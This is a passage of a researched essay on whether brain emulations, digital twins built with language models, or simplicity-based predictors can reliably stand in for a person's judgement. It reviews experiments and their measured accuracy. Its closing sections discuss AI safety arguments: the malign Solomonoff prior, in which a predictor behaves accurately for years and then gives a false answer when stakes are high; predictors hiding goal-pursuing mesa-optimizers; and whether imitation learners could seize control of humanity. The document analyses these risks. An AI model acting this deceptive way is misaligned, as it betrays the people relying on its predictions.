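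The gerbil comparison helps someone who wants a proxy, whichever side is right about free will. Freebits that carry no information about what S valued would mostly tip choices where she was almost evenly divided. A copy that used random draws instead would still refuse whatever she would have firmly refused. Aaronson's argument would therefore imply a real but limited loss, since nobody could promise that the copy would have the right odds in close cases.

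### What a scan leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of brain cells and where they touch, but very little of the molecular detail that determines how strong a synapse is or how easily a neuron fires, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Nobody can yet work these properties out reliably from structure alone. Recording the brain's activity before scanning it helps, but many different settings of a model can fit the same recordings. To choose between them, researchers usually have to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

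Engineers call this problem system identification, which means finding out how an unknown component turns inputs into outputs. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, told the AI safety research institute MIRI that the roadmap deals almost entirely with acquiring structure and doesn't address system identification. He thinks researchers can't settle the right level of detail without it.

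In the fruit fly, five neurons drive the muscle that pulls the wings down, and they fire one after another in a regular order. Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight*, traced this order to weak electrical synapses, which are direct electrical contacts between cells. When they greatly reduced these contacts, the order broke down, and when they strengthened them, the neurons began to fire together. A model that left the contacts out, or included them at the wrong strength, would produce the wrong firing pattern even if its wiring diagram were otherwise perfect.

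*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) notes that the software used to reconstruct a fruit fly larva's brain appears to have missed some synapses. Neuroscientists think that synapses store memories, so similar omissions in a human scan might leave the emulation with missing or distorted memories.

Much of what influences a decision isn't part of the brain's wiring and changes over minutes or hours. Neuromodulators such as dopamine alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and hormones reach the brain through the blood. Zanichelli and colleagues report that animal brains use hundreds of modulating signals, which most brain models omit, and that sensors exist for only a small fraction of these signals. Their minimum requirements for a brain emulation include several interacting systems of neuromodulation, an accurate wiring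 diagram, and synapses that grow and disappear. They stress that a model could meet these requirements and still be inaccurate.

The body raises a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that builders will need to simulate only the brain and some parts of the body. That may well be enough for multiplication or remembering a name, but it is less obviously enough for a decision about pain, food or risk, where a racing heart or an empty stomach may influence the choice. S's copy would need some bodily state when it considered artificial feeding, and its operators would have to choose one. They could give it the hormone levels of a frightened patient or those of a calm, healthy woman, and might get different answers. S herself would also have varied with her bodily state, but nobody else would have chosen that state for her.

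### How far brain models have got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Zhao and colleagues' *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (2024) describes one of the most complete models, in which 136 simulated neurons move a simulated body towards food along a zigzag path like a real worm's. The team tuned the network until the correlations between its neurons' activity roughly matched those that others had recorded in living worms. The model represents a typical worm rather than a particular one. Some sceptics are unconvinced even by models like this, and the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) quotes their complaint that there is "Still no convincing digital worm".

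In 2024, Shiu and colleagues published a model of the entire fruit fly brain in *Nature*. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, found by trial and error (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. The wiring came from one female fly that had died for the scan, so they could only check the model's predictions against other flies.

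Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports 95% accuracy for this work, while Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports 91%. Neither figure measures how often the model chose what a particular fly would have chosen.

Both articles were about Eon Systems, a startup that claimed in 2026 to have linked a model of this kind to a simulated body. In its video, a virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The original scan had covered only the brain, so the company could not trace the motor neurons to the muscles. It connected the brain's signals to ready-made movement patterns instead. The model's synapses don't change with experience, so it can't form long-term memories. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had published the code for the brain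 model but not for the new part, the link to the body.

A better wiring diagram, released in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with about 166,700 neurons. People spent 44 person-years correcting it, according to the Chinese news article *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (新智元, 2026). The nerve cord carries commands to the body, so a simulated brain can now control a simulated fly through the fly's own wiring. Within days, a graduate student had used an AI model to put a virtual fly into the game Minecraft, and the article presented this as a sign that whole-brain emulation was becoming something one person could do at home. Mineault looked into the many demonstrations that followed and disagreed, writing that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run all the way from sensation to movement through the fly's wiring. The maker of a fly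 that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said that it had been trained on one song and couldn't play others. Some other projects added so much trainable software that the wiring hardly mattered.

Work on mice comes closer to matching individuals, though only for a small part of the brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues recorded neurons in the visual cortex of several mice while the animals watched videos. They trained a network to predict each neuron's activity, then adapted it to new mice using a little data from each. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for how consistently each neuron repeats its own response, much as one would adjust for a person's retest consistency. The network also predicted responses well for kinds of images it had not been trained on, such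 as moving dots. However, it does not predict what a mouse will do. It also isn't an emulation, because its inner workings don't copy the mouse's wiring.

Mitelut conjectures that a model trained only on enough recordings of an animal's neural activity and behaviour could become indistinguishable from the animal, without anyone mapping its synapses. He calculates that recording 15 rodents at 128 sites for two years would produce about as much data as he thinks was used to train GPT-4. No one has tried this approach on that scale.

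Emulating a human brain is much further off. Researchers have run simulations of roughly the human brain's size on large computers, but they did this to test the computers, and the simulations used simplified neurons and did not copy any particular person's wiring. A 2025 article by the Allen Institute, *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

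Zanichelli and colleagues scored published brain models on ten features and found some that no model had. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell precision, and researchers very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual's brain. Without both, it is very hard to test whether a copy behaves like its original or just like a member of the same species.

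### Testing a copy's judgement

If emulations become possible, their builders will have to make thousands of compromises between accuracy and cost. Linssen and Koene assume that emulation will work and ask how builders should make these compromises. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the real person's, and they propose measuring it with a large set of functional tests.

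Some of these tests compare patterns of neural activity. If a simulation's time steps are too long, for example, its neurons start to fire in artificial unison, and shortening the steps removes the effect. Other tests measure what the person can do, such as finding a way through a maze, remembering a figure, naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, or recalling a private memory. The aim is to match the original rather than score highly, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Builders could also run several versions of one emulation with different settings and see whether those that need less computation behave differently.

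Linssen and Koene consider such tests necessary but not sufficient. They recommend testing right after the upload, because losing a biological body may change someone's needs, desires and goals, and testers who wait could mistake these changes for faults in the copy.

Most of the tests they describe measure abilities, and a copy could pass them all while judging differently from its original. Suppose the model handles one neuromodulator incorrectly, making S's copy slightly less afraid of dependence than she was. The copy would still remember her grandmother's long illness in every detail, solve puzzles at her speed and talk like her. The flaw would appear only when the copy had to decide whether living longer was worth becoming dependent on others.

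A test of judgement would therefore need choices between things the person cares about. Testers would include both close calls and easy cases, and would change one consideration at a time, as with Ana's rebate. They would also compare the copy with a stranger's emulation and with a simple predictive model. If the simple model did just as well as the copy, testers would learn little about whether the scan had captured the person's judgement.

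Destructive scanning complicates such a test because the original has to answer before the scan. The copy will remember those answers, so asking it the same questions would partly test its memory. Testers could disguise repeated cases among many similar ones, as in the kidney studies, or use new cases that follow the same pattern. The copy's own odds of giving each answer are easier to measure, because its operators can keep returning it to the same starting state, though whether it is right to do so is a separate question.

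The original's odds would remain uncertain, and that limits how small a flaw the test can find. Suppose the original accepts a certain kind of gamble 80% of the time and the copy accepts it 70% of the time. For the gap to be twice its standard error, testers need about

n = 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² = 64

independent answers from the original. For a gap of two percentage points they need 1,600, which is more than most people would put up with before an operation.

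Researchers could first try the whole procedure on animals, which could be tested for longer than people would tolerate. They could teach mice to choose between a small, certain drink and a larger, uncertain one, record each mouse's choices for months, and then scan the mice and build the copies. If the method worked, each copy would be as cautious or reckless as its original when it faced new gambles.

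## How well models built from a person's answers predict that person

Digital twins are far easier to test than brain emulations, because they already exist and the people they model can answer the same questions. Several teams have run such tests, and their main results seem to conflict. One team reported that its twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers. Another found that its twins were only slightly more accurate than a language model given no information about the person.

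### Making a digital twin

To build a twin, researchers first collect the person's answers to questions. In 2025 Toubia and colleagues released Twin-2K-500, a public data set of answers from 2,058 Americans, who each answered more than 500 questions over four surveys. Peng and colleagues, who built their twins from these data, count 279 questions about personality, 85 that test cognitive abilities, 48 from experiments on biases and rules of thumb, and 40 about whether the person would buy a given product at a given price. The rest cover economic preferences and basic facts such as age, income and religion. Answering all the questions takes nearly two and a half hours.

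Other builders interview people instead. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* describes twins that each pair a language model with the transcript of one person's two-hour interview. An AI conducted the interviews, and each transcript was about 6,500 words long.

The builders then turn this material into text that a language model can use. They can keep every question and answer word for word, or have a model condense them into a portrait of the person. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) compared the two. One woman in their study had chosen the lowest of six options, "Does not apply at all", for a statement about getting annoyed when others take attention away from her. Her portrait recorded only that she does not get annoyed, which would also fit the second-lowest option. When the twins had all the available answers, the word-for-word version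 was more accurate with all three models they tried. Peng and colleagues found less of a difference. Their summary was about a tenth as long as the full record and did about as well, perhaps because it kept exact personality scores.

To get a prediction, the builders give the model this text and a new question, and instruct it to answer as the person would. For example, the text might record that someone has trouble limiting their spending, and the question might be whether they would buy 30 pouches of fruit juice for $9.43. Every twin uses the same model, and only the text differs. The main alternative is fine-tuning.

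Testers must use questions that the person has answered but the twin has not seen. Ideally the person answers them twice, so that testers can also measure how consistent the person's answers are.

### Early results

In an early attempt to model one person, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett (*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*). They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking out the best ones. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then tried to identify his answer among the five. They succeeded 51% of the time, which was better than the 20% expected from guessing but well below the 80% the researchers had expected. On two of the questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

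This tested whether the model could sound like Dennett to people who knew his work well. An answer can sound like him and still defend a position he would have rejected, if his readers find that position plausible for him. Later tests of digital twins compare the model's answers directly with the person's own, so they do not depend on readers' judgement of style.

The best-known study of such models is *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*, by Park, Zou and colleagues, first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, built a model of each person from the interview, and gave the models questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour. The people answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart. In the first version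 of the paper, the models predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

The revised version, from April 2026, adds comparisons that help interpret this figure. Park and colleagues now report 83% for twins made from interviews, 82% for twins made from survey answers, and 86% for twins made from both. Twins made from demographic facts alone reached 74%, nine percentage points below the interview twins. Kinzinger and Hartmann, summarising the same work, give 80% for a personality questionnaire and 66% for economic games, in which players typically decide how much money to share with others or entrust to them.

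Peng and colleagues note that the data behind this study are not public, so outsiders cannot check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. If someone spends ten minutes telling the interviewer about their church, a later question about how often they attend services is a weak test of the model's ability to predict their answers.

Twin-2K-500 gave similar results with public data. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Twin-2K-500 twins, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, had an average accuracy of 71.7%, or 87.7% of retest consistency. The twins also reproduced about half of the experimental effects that Toubia and colleagues checked. But this first test did not include twins that knew only demographic facts, so it could not show how much the other answers contributed.

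### The Columbia study

Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, tried to measure that contribution. Between April and June 2025 they invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The topics included politics, privacy, fairness, news, luxury goods and job preferences. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article. They asked the participants' digital twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, the same questions, and did the same with three simpler stand-ins for comparison.

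| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with all 500 or so answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the improvement over random answers came from the model's general knowledge of how people respond. Demographic facts added about one percentage point of accuracy, and the other 486 answers added 0.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

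The full twins did better on correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Squaring it shows that their predictions account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were not very good at predicting averages either. On a typical outcome, their average was 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average, and Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of about ten people would do roughly as well.

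Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why the extra answers improved the correlation but not the accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics answers 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. Twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5, which is also one point off each time, but puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question about lack of control, the full record raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

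Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the errors and described five distortions. The first is that twins differ too little from each other. Their answers varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answer was on average 0.252 away from the answer of the person it was built to match, but only 0.175 away from the answer of a model that knew nothing about that person.

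The second distortion is stereotyping. Full twins were even closer, at 0.132, to models given only the person's demographics. Although the person had spent more than two hours describing their personality and preferences, their twin mostly gave the answers that the model would give for anyone of the same age, sex, party and income.

Twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderately regular religious attendance. A company that tested a policy on twins would gauge the opinions of its well-off customers more accurately than those of its poorer ones.

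The fourth distortion is ideological. Compared with their originals' answers, the twins' answers were more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants and described targeted advertising as less intrusive. They also expressed more trust in other people and more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. These biases may come from the text the model learned from, or from the later training that turned it into a polite assistant.

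Finally, the twins were too rational and too accurate to match their originals. On questions with a correct answer, they tended to answer perfectly where their originals made mistakes. They also failed to show the attraction effect, in which people become more likely to choose an option when a clearly inferior version of it is added to the list. In a new experiment by Peng and colleagues, people tended to stick with a preselected option, but the twins did not. The twins did show this tendency strongly in a famous older experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of it.

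The highest correlation Peng and colleagues got from any set-up was 0.232, using ordinary GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off. They also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and none did better. A better language model might still improve the predictions somewhat.

They also checked whether the 500 answers contain enough information to predict new ones well. For each outcome, they trained a conventional statistical model on some participants' full records and actual answers to the new question, then used it to predict the other participants' answers. Even with 650 participants in the training data, its correlation stayed below 0.29. A much better twin may therefore need different information about people, and some answers may be hard to predict from any information. Still, without seeing anyone's answers to the new question,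 the twins matched the correlation that the statistical model reached after training on about 180 people, and the accuracy it reached after training on about 75.

### How both kinds of result can be true

Part of the disagreement between the studies comes from the way they report scores, because dividing by retest consistency can flatter a proxy that knows nothing about individuals. People in the original Twin-2K-500 test repeated their own answers with an accuracy of about 82%. If the same figure held for the Columbia questions, the Columbia twins would score

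0.748 / 0.82 = 91%

of retest consistency, which looks better than Park and colleagues' result. The model that knew nothing about anyone would score 90%, and random answers would score 77%. This is only a rough comparison, because the two sets of questions differ and so do some details of the scoring.

The Stanford and Columbia results still differ. In Park and colleagues' study at Stanford, personal information raised the score from 74% to 86% of retest consistency, a much bigger gain than in the Columbia study. The most likely reason is that the Stanford test questions were closer to what the twins had been given. Park and colleagues' most direct test used questions from a broad survey about people's lives and opinions, and some of their twins had seen other answers from the same survey. The Columbia researchers deliberately asked about new things, such as reactions to a hiring algorithm,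 which may be hard to predict from someone's personality scores.

Kinzinger and Hartmann's study supports this explanation. They used 949 answers per person from the 2023 survey of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has interviewed the same households since 1984. They set aside 183 questions at random for testing and built each twin from up to 766 of the other answers. They tested twins of 500 people, using three models small enough to run on a single graphics processor: Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3.

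The best accuracy was 78.8%, with Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. That correlation is three times the Columbia figure and corresponds to about 35% of the variation between people. Personal information clearly improved the predictions. With demographic facts alone, the same Qwen set-up's correlation was 0.299. In another set-up, Qwen's accuracy was about 65% with no personal information, 71% with demographics and 76% with the full record. The full record helped most on questions where the model's default guess was usually wrong, and barely helped where it was usually right.

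Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey gives a model more information about each person than Twin-2K-500 does. The kind of question probably matters as well. Of the 183 test questions, about 41 concerned migration and integration, 30 housing and household equipment, 27 work, and 22 income, taxes and benefits. Only seven concerned attitudes, values or personality. Because the researchers split the questions at random, many test questions must have been closely related to questions whose answers the models already had. If the record shows that someone is retired and owns their flat, a model can infer a good deal about their working hours and rent. Answering such questions correctly takes careful reading of the record and is useful to a market researcher, but it isn't the same as predicting what the person would decide.

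Having the model write out its reasoning before answering raised the correlation for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but hardly changed their accuracy. It also slowed predictions by a factor of 3 to 21, depending on the model.

### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Twins can help predict how a group will respond even when they can't predict how its members' responses differ. Wang and colleagues studied what this means for researchers who want to replace some survey respondents with twins. They reanalysed 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 in which each task came in two versions.

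In one study, a framing experiment, the change of version shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well. But among people who had seen the same version, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.003 between people's answers and those of their twins. A person's own twin therefore predicted their answer essentially no better than another participant's twin would have.

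The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. The highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average response moved in the wrong direction. In another experiment, all twins shown the same version gave the same answer.

These correlations limit how many people the twins can replace. Suppose researchers survey some people, use their answers to correct the twins' average error, and then add predictions from an unlimited number of further twins. If ρ is the correlation between people and twins within each version, the twins can reduce the variance of the researchers' estimate by at most

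ρ²

In the best of the 12 experiments, the correlation was 0.26. Its square is about 7%, so using the twins helps as much as recruiting 7% more participants. For a correlation of 0.028, the gain is less than 0.1%. Wang and colleagues simulated studies that had recruited only 90% of the participants they needed, and the twins could not make up for the missing 10% in any of the 12 experiments.

Wang and colleagues also tried a case that should have suited twins better. An earlier study had asked American Democrats and Republicans how they rated both parties and how they thought the other side would rate them. A person's party strongly affects these answers, and the models were told which party each person supported. GPT-5.4 predicted individuals best, with an average correlation of 0.222. In all three model families compared, newer models came closer to the human averages than older ones, but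 they didn't always predict individuals better. The correlation for individuals rose from 0.190 to 0.222 between GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4, and from 0.017 to 0.111 between two versions of Llama, but fell slightly between two versions of Qwen.

### Finding the answers that matter

A model given 500 of a person's answers may miss the few that are relevant to a given question. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried to find those few automatically, using the Twin-2K-500 questions about buying products. A language model read the product questions, without anyone's answers, and proposed six traits that might influence the choices. It then collected each person's earlier answers that were relevant to each trait. Deng and colleagues kept a trait only if those answers improved predictions for a practice group of 20 people and 20 products.

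The procedure kept two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands, which together drew on just seven earlier questions. It also produced a written rule for using them, under which, for example, dislike of common brands should count only when the product is clearly from a common brand. One participant, who strongly avoided such brands, answered no when asked about a pack of supermarket-brand chicken wings. The twin with the seven answers and the rule also answered no, while a twin with the full record answered yes.

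Deng and colleagues then tested the method on 30 new people and 20 new products. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right 57% of the time with the full record and 62% with the seven answers. The figures were 56% and 63% when its predictions were compared with the same people's answers in a later survey. Three other models, including the full-size GPT-5.4, were not detectably more accurate with the full record than the small model was with the seven answers.

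The people themselves gave the same answer in both surveys 85% of the time, so the improved twins reached about 74% of retest consistency, compared with 59% for a coin toss.

A further check suggests that even this success depended little on information about individuals. Deng and colleagues trained simple decision trees, which predict by asking a short series of yes-or-no questions, on the practice group's actual purchases. One tree received facts about the products along with each person's seven answers, and it was right 65.8% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the seven answers among the people, its accuracy stayed the same. The tree had beaten the twin by learning which products people tend to buy, without using anything personal. A second tree, which received scores for the two traits, reached 68.5% and dropped to 65.2% after shuffling, so personal information added about three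 percentage points. The comparison with the twins slightly favors the trees, because they learned directly from purchases. Deng and colleagues also tried nine traits on a set of tasks about cognitive biases and detected no benefit from any of them.

Social-media posts seem to be an even weaker basis for a twin. Di Cursi and colleagues had four older models (GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) fill in the personality questionnaire, both with posts from 125 Facebook users and with no posts at all. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, Gemma's average error was 0.49 with a person's posts and 0.47 without them. GPT-4's average error was 0.50, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. GPT-4 seems to have treated nearly everyone as fairly open, which was true of most of these users. Giving the models more of a person's writing did not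 reliably reduce the errors.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz and colleagues (2025) presented the model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on about ten million choices by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. To predict a participant's next choice, Centaur uses the experiment's instructions and what that participant has done in it so far. It predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did, and it also worked on some tasks that were not in its training data.

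Centaur adapts to a person only through their earlier choices in the same experiment, so it is more a model of experimental participants in general than of any individual. Its critics doubt that it models people's thinking at all. Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, showed that it could repeat strings of digits far longer than people can ordinarily remember. Liu and Ding, in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the instructions of some experiments with an instruction to give the same response every time. A participant who understood the new instruction would have followed it, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to continue patterns in the choices without relying on the task instructions. A proxy that works this way can predict a person's choices very well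 in familiar experiments, but it would not share the person's reasons for them.

Peng and colleagues also built twins on Centaur, and these did worse than the ones built on GPT. The researchers mention several possible causes, including Centaur's older Llama base model and the unfamiliar format of their questions.

A follow-up by Binz and colleagues may help explain why twins made from ordinary chat models struggle. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann's summary, Binz and colleagues found that the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, make language models behave less like humans. They also found that telling a chat model whom to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals in those experiments. Most digital twins are chat models told whom to imitate.

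### Habits, attitudes and judgements

Someone who wants a proxy to make decisions will care most about questions that require judgement, where a person has to weigh competing considerations. Few of these tests include many such questions. The German household survey mostly covers circumstances and habits, such as what people earn and own. The General Social Survey largely covers attitudes and behaviour, and the questions about juice and chicken wings measure consumer preferences.

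The Columbia studies come closer to testing judgement in places, since participants also judged whether things were fair, rated ideas for creativity and decided which news to share. Correlations in those studies were higher for questions about personality, cognitive skills and how people interact with technology. They were lower for questions about politics, questions that asked whether something was good or bad, and questions where one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, for which the twins tended to give the acceptable answer. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a proxy for moral or political judgement, because people often hold moral and political views that they know others will dislike.

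The near-zero correlations in the bias experiments are harder to interpret. These experiments used judgement tasks in the psychologist's sense, such as estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number. Wang and colleagues found that the twins could not predict who would give a high or low answer. But if a person's answers on these tasks vary a lot from one attempt to the next, an exact copy of that person might have failed too.

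The kidney studies would make a better test, because their repeated pairs already show how often each person changes their answer. Testers could build a twin from someone's first session, use it to predict their choices in the later ones, and compare its predictions with those of the simple statistical model of that person's weights.

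## Whether a model that fits past behaviour can be trusted in new cases

Suppose an official named Marta has received forty bribe offers over twenty years, the largest for $5,000, and refused them all. A strict model predicts that she will refuse any bribe, while a threshold model predicts that she will refuse bribes below $1 million and accept the rest. Both fit her record perfectly, and both will still fit it however many more small bribes she refuses. Their predictions differ only for bribes of $1 million or more, which nobody has ever offered her.

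Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why more evidence of the same sort doesn't help:

P(strict | record) / P(threshold | record) = [P(strict) / P(threshold)] × [P(record | strict) / P(record | threshold)]

Each model assigns the record a probability of 1, so the last fraction equals 1 and the odds between the models don't change. Someone who initially gave the threshold model a 10% chance of being right will still give it 10% after Marta refuses a thousand more small offers. If she refused $1 million, that would rule out this threshold model, but not one that sets her price at $2 million.

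Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and doesn't show which is right. Since every record of behaviour is finite, anyone can construct rival theories like these for any person. High accuracy on new questions, which researchers have measured for digital twins, is reassuring only if the rival theories predict different answers to some of those questions. Someone could ask Marta what she would do for a million dollars, but her answer might not match what she would do with the money in front of her.

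### The simplest program

Most people would bet on the strict model because its rule has no exceptions. To make this preference exact, one can write each model as a computer program and trust it less the longer it is. In a scheme that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, every extra bit halves a program's weight:

weight = 2^(−length in bits)

If the threshold model takes 20 more bits to write than the strict one, it starts with about a millionth of the strict model's weight.

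Christiano's 2012 proposal used simplicity to specify the person whose long reflection would define an AI's goal. He imagined putting someone in a box, recording what went in and what came out, and taking the simplest program that reproduced the record. That program would stand in for the person in an imagined setting with vast resources. As far as Christiano knew, nobody had previously given a precise goal that an AI could pursue without obviously terrible consequences.

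A human mind is so intricate that a slightly wrong model of one will soon make a wrong prediction, so a long record of behaviour rules out many rival models. But the shortest program that still fits the record may not describe the person at all, as Christiano (2011) warned in *Hazards for formal specifications*. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of that description, and finding it would teach us nothing about the person alone.

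Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains how a whole universe might take less information to describe than one of its inhabitants. The paper uses the example of predicting what someone will type next. A program could simulate the typist and the room, the whole Earth, or the entire universe from its beginning. The present state of the Earth takes an enormous amount of information to write down, while the universe may have started in a simple state and followed simple laws ever since. Simulating the universe would take a very long time, but Solomonoff's scheme considers only a program's length. The program would also have to specify where in the universe to find the typing, which Xu expects to be very complicated. He thinks it possible, though not certain, that the universe program would still be the shortest.

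A program like that would predict Marta's real future correctly, because she is in the universe it simulates. But Christiano's proposal depends on her answers to questions she will never face, and there is no obvious way to insert those questions into a program that replays history.

Xu also considers a program that simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants run a simulation of ours. They might work out that someone is using short programs to make predictions, and that their own simulation is supplying some of those predictions. They could then report Marta's behaviour accurately for years and send a false answer once an important decision depended on it. Xu argues that this switch need not make the program longer than one that simply behaves well, because the switch follows from what the inhabitants want and nobody has to write it in. He guesses that a simple universe with such inhabitants,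 and a way of reading its output, might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify.

The LessWrong post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises one objection to this argument. No program can calculate Solomonoff's weights exactly, so beings inside a program could not run such a predictor or simulate anyone else running one. A commenter replied that they might not need to, because a problem usually has many solutions, some far more efficient than others, and influencing a predictor may take much less computing power than running it.

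The AI researchers Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, object to the comparison of lengths. The beings would have to choose which world to imitate, presumably at random from worlds where predictions matter and can be exploited. But a predictor could equally well use the explanation that its data come directly from one of those worlds, without any beings to pass them on. Cohen and Hutter think this explanation is shorter and should get more weight. Picking out one person's keystrokes takes as many bits either way. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should also believe that somebody is feeding us our own experiences. They report that Christiano, who developed the argument for the beings in 2016, considers that argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build.

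Their reply seems plausible, but it is hard to be sure because nobody can measure these program lengths. A real predictor also has to answer in a reasonable time and can't simulate universes. The more practical worry for digital twins is that a short or convenient program may fit a person's record for reasons that have little to do with the person.

### Predicting a person and being one

Developers also train a predictor to be accurate, and Yudkowsky argues that predicting a person is harder than being that person. Wyeth (2025), in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, restates the argument using Yudkowsky's image of an alien actress, who would have to be smarter than the human she is playing to work out what that human will do next.

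Suppose Ana writes a sentence about the groundwater charge. An emulation of Ana would need only one run to write a sentence, though probably a different one. A predictor has the harder task of giving a probability for the sentence she actually wrote. Its trainers can't just have it write a sentence and check for a match, because even a perfect copy of Ana would rarely choose exactly the same words. If her sentence had one chance in a million, someone who estimated that chance by repeatedly running a copy would need millions of runs.

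Language models simplify the task by predicting one word at a time, but each prediction depends on the words before it. By her sixth word, Ana knows what she is trying to say, whereas the predictor has only the first five words and has to infer which thoughts could have produced them. It could run a copy of Ana many times and keep only the runs that began with those five words, but this would waste almost all of the runs.

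Training may therefore favour methods of reasoning that Ana doesn't use, more like those of a detective studying her. Reasoning about Ana leads to the same predictions as reasoning like her on familiar questions, but the detective's theory of her could be wrong on unfamiliar ones. Yudkowsky's larger fear is that a strong predictor would contain a process that pursues goals of its own, which AI researchers call a mesa-optimizer. Wyeth accepts that the argument is sound and that imitators can't be relied on to generalise properly, but he isn't sure that such a process would have any goal beyond accurate prediction.

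### Training on brain data

Wyeth thinks the argument also suggests a remedy. If the model's information makes a person's next action certain, predicting that action takes no more work than simulating the person once. He proposes training the model on detailed recordings from the person's brain and body, along with the person's situations and actions. With enough of this information, simulating the person might become the easiest way to predict them, and the model would not need a detective's methods.

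However, by the time Marta says no to a bribe, her brain has already made the decision, so a model with completely fresh recordings could detect the decision without reproducing the thinking that led to it. Wyeth would prevent this by giving the model older and older recordings as training goes on, so that it has to reproduce more of her thinking. He would also start with an untrained model instead of fine-tuning a large existing one, so that the result probably wouldn't begin much smarter than the person it imitates.

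The biggest obstacle, in his view, is that the recordings and other inputs must contain everything that could affect the person's next action, so that the model only has to predict the person. Suppose the latest recording of Marta's brain is a minute old, and during that minute a colleague knocks on her door. The recording doesn't include the knock, so to predict what Marta does next, the model has to predict the colleague as well, which may again favour the detective's methods. Older recordings make this worse because they leave more time for something to happen, but fresh ones let the model cheat.

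Wyeth says that training would need a very carefully constructed environment, and that he doesn't know how hard one would be to set up. He claims only that some safe way of learning to imitate a person should exist. He suspects that imitation with very large neural networks is not safe by default.

### Probably safe, possibly unfaithful

Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitators. They think an advanced system trained to imitate humans is very unlikely to take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept everyone's death. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell apart from a human, so it would be failing badly at the imitation it was trained to perform.

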